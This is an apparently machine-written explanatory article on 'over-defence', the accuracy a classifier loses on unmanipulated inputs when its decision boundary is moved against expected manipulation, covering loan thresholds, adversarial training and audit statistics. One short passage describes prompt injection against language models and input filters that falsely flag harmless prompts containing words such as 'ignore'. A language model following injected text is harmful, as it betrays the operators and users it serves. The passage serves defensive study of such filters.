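# Over-defence: when moving a classifier's decision boundary against expected manipulation costs accuracy on unmanipulated inputs

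## What it means to move a decision boundary against manipulation

Over-defence is the accuracy a classifier loses when its designers prepare it for manipulation that doesn't occur, or that occurs to a smaller extent than they expected. A classifier is a rule, usually learned by a computer from examples, that sorts inputs into classes, such as loan applications to grant or refuse, or messages that are harmless or malicious. The decision boundary is the line (often a surface in many dimensions) where the rule's answer changes. Anyone who gains from a different answer has a reason to alter the input, so designers often move the boundary to where they expect the altered inputs to land. If the inputs are not altered as expected, the moved boundary misclassifies some that the original boundary would have classified correctly.

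### A lender and its threshold

Take a lender that works out a score for every applicant from income, debts and payment history, and accepts everyone whose score reaches a threshold, say 600. The label is the fact that the lender wants to predict, namely whether the applicant would repay. Applicants who would repay are qualified, the others unqualified. Score and label never match perfectly. Some people with 620 points default and some with 580 would have repaid, so even the best threshold makes two kinds of mistake. A wrong acceptance is a loan to someone who does not repay, and a wrong rejection is a refusal of someone who would have. (The usual term "false positive" travels badly between fields, because a positive is an accepted applicant in lending and an alarm in attack detection.)

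Clean error is the share of unmanipulated inputs that the classifier labels wrongly. An input is unmanipulated if nobody has altered it to change the classifier's answer. If repayment becomes more likely as the score rises, and both kinds of mistake count equally, clean error is lowest when the boundary is at the score where repayment and default are equally likely. Suppose this score is 600.

Suppose applicants now learn the rule, and each can raise their score by up to 40 points without becoming any likelier to repay. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, note that even creditworthy Americans open a certain number of credit lines within a certain period to improve their scores. In the example, everyone between 560 and 599 now reaches 600, and the lender accepts a group in which most will default. Similarly, in *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize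 Improvement* (2025), a firm that screens applicants but ignores gaming admits many unqualified people from just below its threshold, along with a few qualified ones.

So the lender raises the threshold to 640. An applicant with a true score of 600 can still reach it and one with 599 cannot, so the lender makes the same decisions as it would at 600 without manipulation. Milli and colleagues prove more generally that the threshold that is most accurate after everyone has responded is never lower than the one that is most accurate when nobody responds. This holds provided that a better apparent chance of repayment always costs more to reach and a worse one costs nothing.

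People with true scores from 600 to 639 must now inflate them to obtain what their unaltered scores would have earned them before. Milli and colleagues define "social burden" as the expected effort qualified people must make to be accepted, and show that the institution cannot gain accuracy by raising its threshold without increasing this burden. Their result concerns a population that manipulates. If people in this range leave their scores alone, because they are honest, badly informed, or think the effort pointless, the lender refuses them. Most of them would have repaid, so the new wrong rejections outnumber the wrong acceptances that the lender avoids, and clean error rises.

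### Over-defence and under-defence

*Beyond Rational Illusion* (Lv, Mao and colleagues, 2026) defines over-defence for classifiers trained on the assumption that people are rational, meaning they alter their features if and only if the benefit exceeds the cost. Such a classifier exhibits over-defence if it adjusts its rule against manipulations "that are unlikely to occur at deployment" and performs worse as a result. In the paper's example, training raises the threshold from τ to τ′. The classifier then rejects applicants who score between the two, even though they would have passed the original threshold without manipulation. In the lender's case, τ is 600 and τ′ is 640.

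Under-defence is the opposite error, in which people make larger changes than the classifier was built to withstand. If applicants add 70 points when the lender expected 40, everyone from 570 upwards reaches 640, and the lender again accepts people who will mostly default.

Lv and colleagues trace both failures to psychology. People who weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain may skip a manipulation that would have paid, and people who feel far from acceptance may not try. Others misjudge their chances or fear rejection so much that they overshoot. Nothing in the arithmetic depends on these motives, though. A designer who overestimates manipulation for any other reason gets the same wrong rejections. One candidate is plain ignorance of the rule: *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (2026) notes that the standard model takes users to know the classifier exactly. The two failures can also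 occur together, when some applicants do nothing and others go further than expected, and then a change of threshold that reduces one makes the other worse. (Lv and colleagues add a formal condition for when over-defence makes a classifier do worse than its training error promised.)

Work on over-defence predates these two definitions. In 2015, researchers ran tests with less manipulation than a defence assumed, and in 2018 Milli and colleagues wrote about honest people who face a higher bar. The inputs a defended classifier gets wrong depend on what its designers expected, and three expectations dominate the literature.

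### People who respond to a rule at a cost

Strategic classification is the study of classifiers whose subjects may alter their features to be accepted. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this as a two-player game. Jury first publishes a classifier *f*, which outputs +1 (accept) or −1 (reject). Contestant, who has features *x*, sees *f* and may change *x* to *y* at a cost *c(x, y)*. Contestant's payoff is *f(y)* − *c(x, y)*. Jury's payoff is the probability that *f(y)* matches the true label of *x*.

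Contestant's best response is the change with the largest gain after subtracting its cost. Someone the classifier already accepts does not move. Someone it rejects would gain 2 if the classifier's output changed from −1 to +1, so they move to the lowest-cost accepted point if that costs less than 2, and otherwise do not move.

The paper's opening example is school admission. The number of books in a household correlates strongly with a child's success at school, so a school might want to use it, but parents who know this can fill an attic with unread books. Going from 50 books to 100 costs whatever 50 books cost. Hardt and colleagues show that when the cost of a change is the price of the end point minus the price of the starting point, Jury can do no better than a threshold on that price. If Jury publishes a threshold *s*, everyone who starts above *s* − 2 gets in. To admit those who start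 above *t*, Jury therefore publishes *t* + 2, which is the same correction as the lender's extra 40 points in different units. Jury only has to learn from data where to put the threshold.

A defence can rotate the boundary as well as shift it. If a feature is easy to fake, a classifier built for strategic users gives it little weight, however informative it was. Milli and colleagues mention one such feature, the number of likes on a social network page. When nobody fakes the likes, the classifier underuses good evidence.

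Hardt and colleagues also tested what happens when the amount of gaming differs from what their theory predicts. They used 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of them labelled as spam, and compared their method with a support vector machine, a standard classifier that takes no account of gaming. Although they deliberately gave their method a wrong cost function, it did better than the support vector machine once even a small amount of gaming took place. Mixtures of the two classifiers did better still over a range of conditions, which suggests that the pure defence had sacrificed some accuracy.

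Critics of the standard model usually object that it has everyone respond in the same perfectly rational way. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, a survey of predictions that change what they predict, report two objections that Meena Jagadeesan and colleagues raised in 2021: real populations do not respond in the sharp jumps that the model implies, and the rules that are optimal under it impose the greatest social burden within a broad class of alternative assumptions about behaviour. When responses contain some noise, the best rule is less conservative. A designer who takes the standard model literally is therefore likely to move the boundary too far, though by how much depends on the population.

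### Worst-case perturbations within a radius

Image classifiers have a different problem. A change to the pixels too small for a person to notice can make a neural network give the wrong answer. The standard defence is adversarial training, which means training on the worst perturbation of each example within a fixed radius. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, give it an objective that amounts to

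$$\min_{w}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le r}\; \ell\big(f(x+\delta;\, w),\; y\big)\Big]$$

Here *x* is an image, *y* its correct label, *f* the network with parameters *w*, and ℓ the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse; 𝔼 is the average over the data. The perturbation δ can be any change no larger than the radius *r*, such as one that alters no pixel by more than *r*. The inner maximum is an attack, which finds the allowed change that increases the loss most. The outer minimum is the training, which adjusts the parameters to keep the average loss low even under that change. In practice, Mądry and colleagues approximate the attack by taking many small steps, each in a direction that increases the loss, and pulling the image back inside the radius whenever a step leaves it. They then train the network on the resulting images.

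Here, an input can move freely up to a limit. Any wrong answer counts as a successful manipulation, so this setting has no opponent with a goal of its own.

In *Adversaries With Incentives*, Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld (2024) measured how much moving the boundary reduces accuracy when there is no attack. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, a network with ordinary training labelled 93.1% of clean images correctly, compared with 79.8% for an adversarially trained network of the same type. This 13.3-point drop is a clear example of over-defence, though the figure is for one architecture and one data set.

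### Text written to get past a filter

The third kind of expected manipulation is prompt injection, which is text written to make a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of the operator's. Many services built on language models place a filter in front of the model to catch it. The filter rejects an input by flagging it as malicious, so a wrong rejection is a false alarm on a harmless prompt.

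The term "over-defense" already had a narrower meaning in this field before Lv and colleagues defined it for strategic classification. *InjecGuard* (2024) applies it to filters that classify a harmless sentence as malicious because it contains a word common in attacks, such as "ignore". These filters learned a shortcut from the word to the verdict during training, without anyone moving a threshold by hand. The problem persists in some current filters but not others. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that the filter Granite raised false alarms on 1.77% of harmless prompts with one such trigger word and 10.62% of those with three, while another filter, LLaDA-Guard, raised none.

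An attacker can rephrase a request in countless ways. Designers of text filters mostly have a collection of earlier attacks to work from, without a cost function or a radius.

### Why the direction of the movement matters

In the standard strategic model, every user wants a positive classification. Ehrenberg and colleagues describe unqualified users as working against the system and qualified users as cooperating with it. Since both groups raise their scores, the lender can offset the change by raising its threshold by the same amount. In the ideal case, where everyone can add exactly 40 points and does so whenever it helps, the threshold of 640 does not reduce accuracy. Any loss of accuracy comes from the difference between expected and actual behaviour.

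A worst-case adversary pushes each class towards the other. Give one the same 40 points to work with and leave the threshold at 600. It drags a qualified applicant from 630 down to 590 and lifts an unqualified one from 570 to 610, and the lender gets both wrong. Raising the threshold to 640 stops the applicant at 570, but the adversary can now pull a qualified applicant from 670 down to 630. Wherever the threshold stands, qualified people less than about 40 points above it and unqualified people up to 40 points below it are within reach. Moving it only changes who they are. The lender escapes only if hardly anyone scores near the threshold, or if it finds other evidence that the adversary cannot alter so easily. (Part of the robust error, the share of inputs that are mislabelled already or can be mislabelled by a perturbation within the radius, therefore survives any choice of threshold.)

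An over-defended classifier can do either worse or better when the expected manipulation is absent than when it is present. A lender with a cutoff of 640 does worse, because it turns away the people from 600 to 639. The adversarially trained network of Ehrenberg and colleagues does better, with 79.8% accuracy on clean images against 45.5% under the attack it was trained against. It is over-defended only by comparison with the undefended network, which reaches 93.1% on clean images. Checking only whether accuracy dropped between training and use would therefore catch the lender's mistake but miss the network's.

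The cancellation also depends on the assumption that users always want the positive classification. Levanon and Rosenfeld (2022) single out this assumption in *Generalized Strategic Classification and the Case of Aligned Incentives*. It suits loans, but they regard it as too narrow a view of what users want in general. The cancellation fails for text filters for a different reason. Attackers rewrite their text until it passes, but most people with a harmless request send it unchanged, so they don't offset the effect of a stricter filter.

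## Measuring what the move costs on unmanipulated inputs

To measure how much accuracy a moved boundary loses, we only need to examine the inputs on which the old and new classifiers disagree. An undefended classifier *f* and a defended classifier *g* each accept or reject the same unmanipulated inputs, and the disagreement region *D* is the set of inputs on which their decisions differ. For the lender who raises the threshold from 600 to 640, *D* consists of the applicants who score from 600 to 639.

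### The disagreement identity

Let *P(D)* be the share of unmanipulated inputs that fall in *D*, and let *e* be the share of those that the undefended classifier gets wrong. Then

$$\mathrm{err}(g)-\mathrm{err}(f)=P(D)\,(1-2e)$$

where err is clean error. The proof is short. Outside *D* the two classifiers give the same answer, so they are right together or wrong together, and these inputs add the same amount to both errors. Inside *D* one classifier accepts and the other rejects. Since an applicant is either qualified or not, exactly one of them is right. The undefended classifier is wrong on a share *e* of the region and the defended one on the remaining 1 − *e*, which makes the difference *P(D)*(1 − *e*) − *P(D)e*.

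Moving the boundary across a large region can therefore reduce clean accuracy only slightly. If *e* is close to one half, the undefended classifier did little better than a coin toss on these inputs, so reversing its answers barely changes accuracy. If *e* is above one half, the move improves clean accuracy. Accuracy falls by the region's full share of inputs only if the undefended classifier was right about everyone in it.

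Counting the decisions that change when the boundary moves is no substitute for measuring the accuracy lost. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) gives the example of two classifiers with accuracies of 91% and 90%, which may disagree on as little as 1% of inputs or as much as 19%. Switching from the better classifier to the other lowers accuracy by one point in both cases. At 1% disagreement, the better classifier is right on every disputed input, so *e* is 0. At 19%, it is wrong on 9 of every 19 disputed inputs. *Understanding Prediction Discrepancies in Machine Learning Classifiers* (2021) likewise argues that classifiers with similar performance can disagree over a very large region.

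The share of inputs on which the two classifiers disagree is at least the difference between their error rates and, by a lemma in *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021), at most their sum. Ehrenberg and colleagues' two CIFAR-10 networks, with clean accuracies of 93.1% and 79.8%, must therefore disagree on between 13.3% and 27.1% of images.

With ten classes, the identity needs a correction because the two networks can give different wrong answers for the same image. *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction* (2023) treats a change from one wrong answer to another as benign and uses "negative flip" only for a change from right to wrong. The accuracy lost is the share of negative flips minus the share of changes from wrong to right. If both classifiers are wrong on a share *b* of the region, the loss is *P(D)*(1 − 2*e* + *b*), so the two-class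 formula would understate it.

The raised threshold turns away some qualified people, as in Lv and colleagues' example, but it also turns away some unqualified ones. The identity subtracts the second group from the first to give a net figure.

### A worked example with two overlapping groups

Suppose qualified and unqualified applicants are equally numerous, and each group's scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1. The mean is 1 for qualified applicants and −1 for unqualified ones. The most accurate threshold is 0, where the two curves cross. With this threshold, the classifier rejects the 15.9% of qualified applicants who score more than one standard deviation below their group's mean and accepts the 15.9% of unqualified applicants who score more than one above theirs, so its clean error is 15.9%.

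A designer who expects applicants to add up to 1 to their scores raises the threshold from 0 to 1. If nobody adds anything, the disagreement region is everyone who scores between 0 and 1. It contains 34.1% of the qualified and 13.6% of the unqualified, so *P(D)* is the average of the two, 0.239. The undefended classifier accepted all of them and was wrong about the unqualified, so *e* is 0.136/(0.341 + 0.136), or 0.285. Clean error therefore rises by 0.239 × (1 − 0.570) = 0.103, or 10.3 points, to 26.1%. Counting errors directly gives the same result, since the new threshold rejects half of the qualified applicants and accepts 2.3% of the unqualified.

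Moving the boundary to 0.5 lowers accuracy on unmanipulated inputs by only 2.9 points. The table adds a shorter and a longer move, and compares the exact loss with an approximation derived in the next paragraphs.

| New threshold | *P(D)* | *e* | Cost in points | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.060 | 0.438 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.121 | 0.380 | 2.90 | 3.02 |
| 1 | 0.239 | 0.285 | 10.27 | 12.10 |
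| 2 | 0.420 | 0.187 | 26.27 | 48.39 |

### Why half the move costs about a quarter

Halving the move from 1 to 0.5 roughly halves the region where the old and new classifiers disagree, from 23.9% of applicants to 12.1%. It also keeps the old decisions for applicants between 0.5 and 1, about whom the old classifier was right most often. The odds are close to even for the applicants still in dispute, so reversing the old decisions about them lowers accuracy only slightly on average.

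Let η(*x*) be the probability that an applicant with score *x* is qualified, and *p*(*x*) the density of scores, meaning the share of applicants per unit of score around *x*. Rejecting the applicants at *x* instead of accepting them creates errors at the rate η(*x*) and removes them at the rate 1 − η(*x*), so the net increase is 2η(*x*) − 1 per applicant. The total cost of raising a threshold from τ to τ + Δ is

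$$\int_{\tau}^{\tau+\Delta}\big(2\eta(x)-1\big)\,p(x)\,dx$$

Audibert and Tsybakov (2007), in *Fast learning rates for plug-in classifiers*, state the general result that a rule's excess error over the best possible rule is the average, over all inputs, of a quantity equal to |2η − 1| where the two rules differ and zero elsewhere. Since this average is never negative, moving away from the best classifier can't reduce clean error.

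If the old threshold is the most accurate one, then η(τ) = ½ and the integrand starts at zero. A little further along, it is about 2η′(τ)(*x* − τ)*p*(τ), where η′ is the slope of η. Integrating this up to Δ gives

$$\text{cost}\approx \eta'(\tau)\,p(\tau)\,\Delta^2$$

The region contains a share of about *p*(τ)Δ of the applicants. Doubling the move therefore roughly doubles the number of disputed applicants and quadruples the accuracy loss. In the example, η′(0) is 0.5 and *p*(0) is 0.242, so the loss is about 0.121Δ². This approximation is good up to about half a standard deviation, but it is too high by nearly a fifth at one standard deviation. It is useless at two, because η has levelled off near 1 and few applicants have scores that high.

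The same holds for more complicated boundaries. In *Informative Label Missingness in Multiclass Classification*, Setoudehtazangi and McLachlan (2026) prove that excess error is quadratic in small changes to the best classifier's parameters, for any number of features and classes. They sum contributions along the boundary to get the coefficient, so a parameter change that doesn't shift the boundary to first order adds no error at this order. In *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training*, Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues (2024) find that linear classifiers can be defended against attacks in some directions without losing accuracy, while defending in other directions involves a trade-off.

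These results depend on η passing smoothly through one half. Suppose instead that it jumps from 0.2 to 0.8 at the threshold, because people on either side of a score of 600 really do differ. Then each applicant just above the line whom the move reclassifies adds 0.6 expected errors, and the total added by a small move grows in proportion to Δ. The margin assumption that Audibert and Tsybakov study limits how many inputs lie near the boundary. It requires that the share of inputs for which η is within *t* of one half, but not equal to it, be at most a constant times *t*^α. In the two-Gaussian population α is 1. A larger α means that fewer inputs lie near even odds, so a short move affects very few people, but their cases are more clear-cut.

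Moving the boundary can change many decisions while lowering accuracy only slightly. Under a condition of the same kind, *Beyond Tsybakov* (2025) bounds the size of the disagreement with the best classifier by a power of the excess error. For a population like the Gaussian one, the power is one half, so the bound allows a lot of disagreement. A move that lowers accuracy by one percentage point there changes the answer for about 7% of applicants.

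### Old thresholds that were not optimal

The quadratic rule assumes that the move starts from the most accurate threshold. Suppose it starts a distance δ above it. As long as both distances are small, the cost of a further move Δ is about

$$\eta'(\tau^*)\,p(\tau^*)\,\big[(\Delta+\delta)^2-\delta^2\big]$$

with τ* the most accurate threshold. A small move now costs about 2δΔ times the constant, in proportion to its length. In the Gaussian example, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 1 costs 7.4 points, whereas the equally long move from 0 to 0.5 costs 2.9. An institution that had already made its rule stricter as a precaution, and then adds a second allowance for the same manipulation, pays this higher rate.

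If the old threshold was too lenient, δ is negative and the first part of the move improves clean accuracy. A lender who moves the threshold from −0.5 to 0 gains 2.9 points of clean accuracy, and one who continues to 0.5 loses those 2.9 points again. The thresholds −0.5 and 0.5 have the same clean error, 18.8%, although 24.2% of applicants get a different answer, and *e* is one half.

Some deviation from the optimum is normal because designers estimate thresholds from data. Setoudehtazangi and McLachlan show that the expected excess error from estimation shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of training examples, provided the statistical model behind the classifier is correct. A classifier trained on a few hundred cases may be far enough from the optimum for the linear term to matter.

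### When the two errors have different costs

A default usually costs a lender more than a missed customer. Let a wrong acceptance cost *c*ₐ and a wrong rejection *c*ᵣ. Raising a threshold changes every disputed answer from accept to reject, so the average cost per applicant changes by

$$P(D)\,\big[(1-e)\,c_r-e\,c_a\big]$$

The move breaks even at *e* = *c*ᵣ/(*c*ₐ + *c*ᵣ), which is 0.2 if a default costs four times as much as a lost customer. The move from 0 to 1 in the example has an *e* of 0.285, so it saves such a lender money even if nobody manipulates, although it lowers accuracy by 10.3 points. It saves money because the starting threshold of 0 was too low for this lender, whose cheapest threshold is 0.69, the score at which four in five applicants are qualified. For moves starting from 0.69, the quadratic rule applies again, with the constant η′*p* multiplied by (*c*ₐ + *c*ᵣ)/2.

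A defence that rotates the boundary also accepts some people whom the old classifier rejected. For them, the two error costs swap places in the formula. If *e* is the old classifier's error rate among the newly accepted, their part of the region contributes its share of inputs times [(1 − *e*)*c*ₐ − *e c*ᵣ]. The designer has to estimate *e* separately for the newly accepted and the newly rejected, because the old classifier's errors in the two groups have different costs.

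### An audit that needs labels only for disagreements

Nobody knows η and *p* exactly for a real population, but the identity lets an auditor estimate the loss in accuracy without them. The auditor runs both classifiers on a batch of unmanipulated inputs and counts the disagreements, which requires no labels, then finds the true labels for a random sample of the disagreements.

Suppose the batch has 10,000 inputs and the classifiers disagree on 600. The auditor obtains labels for 200 of the 600, and the undefended classifier is wrong on 70. Then *P(D)* is 0.06, *e* is 70/200 = 0.35, and the estimated accuracy loss is 0.06 × (1 − 0.70) = 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points. The standard error of *e* is √(0.35 × 0.65/200), about 0.034. Multiplying it by 2 × 0.06 gives the standard error of the accuracy loss, about 0.4 points, so a 95% interval runs from about 1.0 to 2.6 points. Uncertainty about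 the 6% hardly widens this interval.

If the auditor had labelled inputs at random from the whole batch, an interval this narrow would have required roughly 3,500 labels, since 94 of every 100 would have gone to inputs on which the classifiers agree. *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (2019) describes a system that uses this shortcut to test each new version of a model before release. If the new predictions differ from the old on 10% of the data, only that 10% needs labels. In the paper's example, a team has to label 2,188 items a day, which takes about three hours at five seconds each.

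Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues (2026), in *When Disagreement Labels Do Not Identify F1 Rankings*, write the same identity in counts and show that it fails for F1, a common score that combines the share of positive items a classifier finds with the share of its positive answers that are correct. In their example, two classifiers disagree on three of ten items. The first calls all three positive, the second calls them negative, and one of them is in fact positive. The second classifier is more accurate by one item in ten, whatever the other labels are. The first has the higher F1 (1/5 against 0) if both classifiers rejected the three remaining positives, but the lower F1 (4/5 against 6/7) if both accepted them.

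An auditor who must report F1 therefore also needs some labels for agreements, though the number can be small. Across 3,200 pairs of classifiers, each tested on 500 items, Fernández-Barrios and colleagues needed about 75 labels on average to choose a classifier whose F1 was guaranteed to be within 0.01 of the better one's. About 55 of those labels were for disagreements.

Calculating separate error rates for qualified and unqualified people also requires more than labels for the cases where the two classifiers disagree. In *Discordant pair analysis for sample efficient model evaluation*, Musgrove, Radtke and Haddad (2023) tested an updated neural network that screens heart recordings for atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm. The old and new networks disagreed on 307 of 4,302 recordings, and experts labelled only those. To calculate specificity, the share of recordings without atrial fibrillation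 that the network correctly dismisses, the researchers had to assume how many recordings were free of it and how well the old network performed. They estimated a specificity of 87.5% for the new network, close to the 88.9% they found on a second, fully labelled set of 1,372 recordings from other patients.

The agreement is only partly reassuring, because the estimate combined an assumed accuracy of 72.7% for the old network with a gain of 14.8 points, whereas on the second set the old network reached 81.4% and the gain was 7.5 points. Measuring over-defence requires only the difference in clean error, which an auditor can calculate from labels for the inputs on which the two networks disagree. Those labels are also enough when different kinds of error are weighted unequally, as long as the auditor expresses the result per input and not per qualified person.

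### McNemar's test

McNemar's test checks only whether the observed difference in accuracy could be due to chance. It compares two classifiers on the same inputs and uses only those that one classifier gets right and the other gets wrong. With two classes, these are all the inputs on which the classifiers disagree. Under the null hypothesis, as *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) explains, neither classifier performs better, so each should be right on about half of these inputs. The guide favours McNemar's test over a test for a difference between two proportions, which treats the two error rates as if they came from separate samples even though both classifiers were tested on the same inputs.

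In the audit above, the undefended classifier wins 130 disputes and the defended one 70. The usual statistic is

$$\chi^2=\frac{(|130-70|-1)^2}{130+70}=17.4$$

Under the null hypothesis, a value above 3.84 occurs about one time in twenty and one above 17 only a few times in 100,000. The formula is unreliable when there are few disputes, and *Calibrated Tree-Neural Fusion for Fine-Grained Vegetation Community Classification* (2026) switches to exact binomial probabilities when there are fewer than 25. If the undefended classifier is right in 9 of 12 disputes, the exact two-sided *p*-value is 0.15. The exact test is conservative, and *Counterfactual Explanation Algorithms for Behavioral and Textual Data* (2019) uses a "mid-p" variant, which counts only half the probability of the observed result and gives 0.09 in this example.

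A defence can reduce accuracy on unmanipulated inputs even when a test finds no significant difference. In a simulated comparison in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020), McNemar's test detected a real difference only about a quarter of the time with 500 test items and nearly 80% of the time with 2,000. The lender's audit has the same limitation. If the defence truly lowered accuracy by half a point, spread over the same 600 disputes, an audit of 200 labels would miss it nearly four times out of five. The interval is more useful than the *p*-value for deciding how far to move the boundary, because it includes the largest loss of accuracy that is plausible given the data.

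### Keeping manipulated inputs out of the sample

These estimates are valid only if the inputs are unmanipulated. Manipulated inputs usually make the defence look better than it is. Suppose 60 people in the lender's batch had true scores below the old threshold and inflated them to land in the disputed range, and 48 of them would default. Including them brings the number of disputes to 660, raises *e* to 0.39, and lowers the estimated accuracy loss from 1.8 points to 1.4. This error is easy to make because records collected under an existing rule already contain people's responses to that rule.

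Keeping the rule secret offers limited protection against manipulation because, as Hardt and colleagues point out, information about a classifier may leak and outsiders can often work out the rule from its decisions. A safer source of unmanipulated inputs is data from before anyone knew that the feature would count, or from people for whom nothing depended on the score. A lender can also replace what applicants report with values from a source they don't control, such as tax records. Old data may no longer resemble current applicants, however, and the ease.ml/ci method assumes a population that doesn't change. Volunteers with nothing at stake may also differ from people who want a loan. An auditor who has two such sources can run the audit on both and compare the results.

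Test sets made for measuring robustness are suitable only if the auditor can separate out the original inputs. Tanner and colleagues split error under attack into clean error and "boundary error", the share of inputs that a classifier labels correctly but that an attacker could push across the boundary. A defence can reduce boundary error while increasing clean error, and an auditor who sees only the total would miss the increase.

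The labels need as much care as the inputs. Once the stricter threshold is in use, the lender rejects the disputed applicants and never learns whether they would have repaid. It has to do the audit while the old threshold is still in use, or continue lending to a random selection of disputed applicants. If people assign the labels, they should not know which classifier gave which answer. Disputed inputs often lie close to the boundary, where labelling is hardest, and random mistakes shrink the estimate. If one label in ten is wrong, a true drop in accuracy of 1.8 points appears as 1.4. The auditor should also leave out any inputs used to train the undefended classifier. That classifier probably gets them right more often than new ones, which lowers *e* and exaggerates the drop.

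### Repeating the audit by subgroup

An average cost of 1.8 points can hide a much larger loss for one group. Suppose the 10,000 applicants consist of 8,000 in group A and 2,000 in group B, with 300 disputes in each. The auditor labels 100 disputes from each group and finds the undefended classifier wrong on 45 in group A and 25 in group B. The identity holds within each group, so the cost can be calculated separately. In group A, disputes make up 3.75% of applicants and the cost is 0.4 points. In group B, they make up 15% and the cost is 7.5 points, with an interval of about 4.8 to 10.2. Pooling the two groups still gives 70 errors in 200 labels and an overall cost of 1.8 points.

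A gap like this arises when one group's scores cluster just above the old threshold, or when the scores in that range are more reliable for one group than for the other. The audit has to sample disputes separately by group to detect it, since a simple random sample may contain very few from a small group. If group B is also less likely to manipulate, its members bear most of the cost of a defence against other people's behaviour. (A later section deals with the abstention set, the people whom the designer expected to manipulate but who did not.)

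*Agnostic Multi-Group Active Learning* (2023) shows that finding which classifier is better for the worst-served group requires each group's total error, including errors on inputs where the classifiers agree. Labels for the disagreements alone are not enough. If the undefended classifier's error was 10% for group B and 25% for group A, the defence raises B's error to 17.5% and A remains the worst served. If both groups started at 15%, the defence raises B's error to 22.5% and B becomes the worst served. An institution that has to meet a standard for every group therefore needs labels for a random sample of agreements from each group, as well as for the disagreements.

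## When the moved boundary does worse than its training error promised

A lender can find out which of two classifiers is more accurate on unmanipulated inputs by labelling the inputs on which they disagree, but it may also want to know whether its defended classifier will do as well in use as it did in training. When the lender chooses the threshold of 640, it assumes that everyone who can gain from a higher score will inflate theirs, and it counts its mistakes on the inflated scores. Its training error is therefore a forecast for a population that manipulates as expected. Lv and colleagues give a condition under which the error in use exceeds this forecast because some people did not manipulate (Proposition 4.3).

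### The abstention set

Let *g* be the defended classifier (*f*_R in Lv and colleagues' notation). Let *b*(*x*) be the expected endpoint for a person with true features *x*, meaning the features they would present if they were perfectly rational. Training minimises the number of mistakes at these endpoints. The abstention set *A* contains the people who stay at *x* even though *b*(*x*) differs from *x*.

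People may also abstain because they misread the rule, and not only for the psychological motives that Lv and colleagues name. *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification* (Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh, 2024) models people who misjudge how much weight a classifier gives to each feature. Some wrongly believe that they already pass, or that passing would take more change than they can manage. Both groups do nothing, although a rational person in their place would act.

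The proposition uses two probabilities, both calculated within *A*:

$$\tau_A=\Pr\big(g(X)\neq g(b(X))\mid X\in A\big),\qquad \varepsilon_R=\Pr\big(g(b(X))\neq Y\mid X\in A\big)$$

*X* is a randomly chosen person's features, and *Y* is that person's true label. τ_A is the rate at which the defended classifier gives different answers for a person's true features and their expected endpoint. ε_R is the residual training error, the share of abstainers whom the classifier would have labelled wrongly even if they had manipulated as expected.

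### The proof, and where the factor 2 comes from

Lv and colleagues count a wrong answer as 1 and a right answer as 0, so the average loss is the error rate. Suppose someone in *A* was expected at *b*(*x*) but turns up at *x*. This creates a mistake if the classifier would have been right at the endpoint and is wrong at *x*. It removes a mistake if the classifier would have been wrong at the endpoint and is right at *x*. The increase in the error rate on *A* is therefore

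$$\Pr(\text{wrong at }x,\ \text{right at }b(x))-\Pr(\text{right at }x,\ \text{wrong at }b(x))$$

Since there are only two labels, a classifier that gives different answers at *x* and *b*(*x*) is right at exactly one of them. It gives different answers for a share τ_A of the abstainers. At most a share ε_R were mislabelled at the endpoint *b*(*x*), so at least τ_A − ε_R were right there and are wrong at *x*. These are new mistakes. The mistakes removed were all wrong at the endpoint, so their share is at most ε_R. The error rate among abstainers therefore rises by at least τ_A − 2ε_R.

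Suppose 30 of 100 abstainers get a different answer because they stayed where they were, and the classifier would have mislabelled 10 of the 100 at their endpoints. In the worst case for the proposition, all 10 are among the 30. The changed answers then include 20 new mistakes and 10 corrections, for a net increase of 10 mistakes. Each endpoint error among the 30 reduces the net increase by two because it replaces a new mistake with a correction.

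To get from the abstainers to the whole population, Lv and colleagues multiply by the share of people who abstain:

$$\text{error in use}-\text{training error}\;\ge\;P(A)\,(\tau_A-2\varepsilon_R)$$

If 8% of applicants abstain in the example, the error in use is at least 0.8 points above the training error. The right-hand side is positive whenever τ_A exceeds 2ε_R, the condition in the proposition.

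### How tight the bound is

The bound assumes that the endpoint errors overlap with the changed answers as much as possible. Let *w* be the probability, within *A*, that the two answers differ and the one at the endpoint is wrong. New mistakes then make up τ_A − *w* of the abstainers and corrections make up *w*, so the exact increase on *A* is

$$\tau_A-2w$$

The disagreement identity also applies to a single classifier at two positions, rather than two classifiers at the same position. *w* is at most the smaller of τ_A and ε_R, and it can be zero unless τ_A + ε_R > 1. The table gives the resulting range for the exact increase.

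| τ_A | ε_R | Bound, τ_A − 2ε_R | Possible increase on *A* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 to 0.30 |
| 0.15 | 0.10 | −0.05 | −0.05 to 0.15 |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | −0.15 | −0.05 to 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.285 | 0.43 | 0.43 exactly |

With τ_A at 0.15 the condition fails, but because it is sufficient and not necessary, abstention may still raise the error among abstainers by as much as 15 points. If endpoint errors are no more common among people whose answer changes than among other abstainers, *w* is τ_A times ε_R and the increase is τ_A(1 − 2ε_R). The increase is 0.12 in the second row, and it is positive whenever the classifier is right about more than half of the abstainers at their endpoints.

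Lv and colleagues argue that the condition is typical in practice, citing a simulation in which over-defence error grew steadily as people behaved less rationally. This growth is evidence that τ_A exceeds 2*w*, but it doesn't establish the stronger requirement that τ_A exceeds 2ε_R. A designer who has labels for the abstainers can skip the bound and count *w* directly.

### When people respond to the deployed classifier

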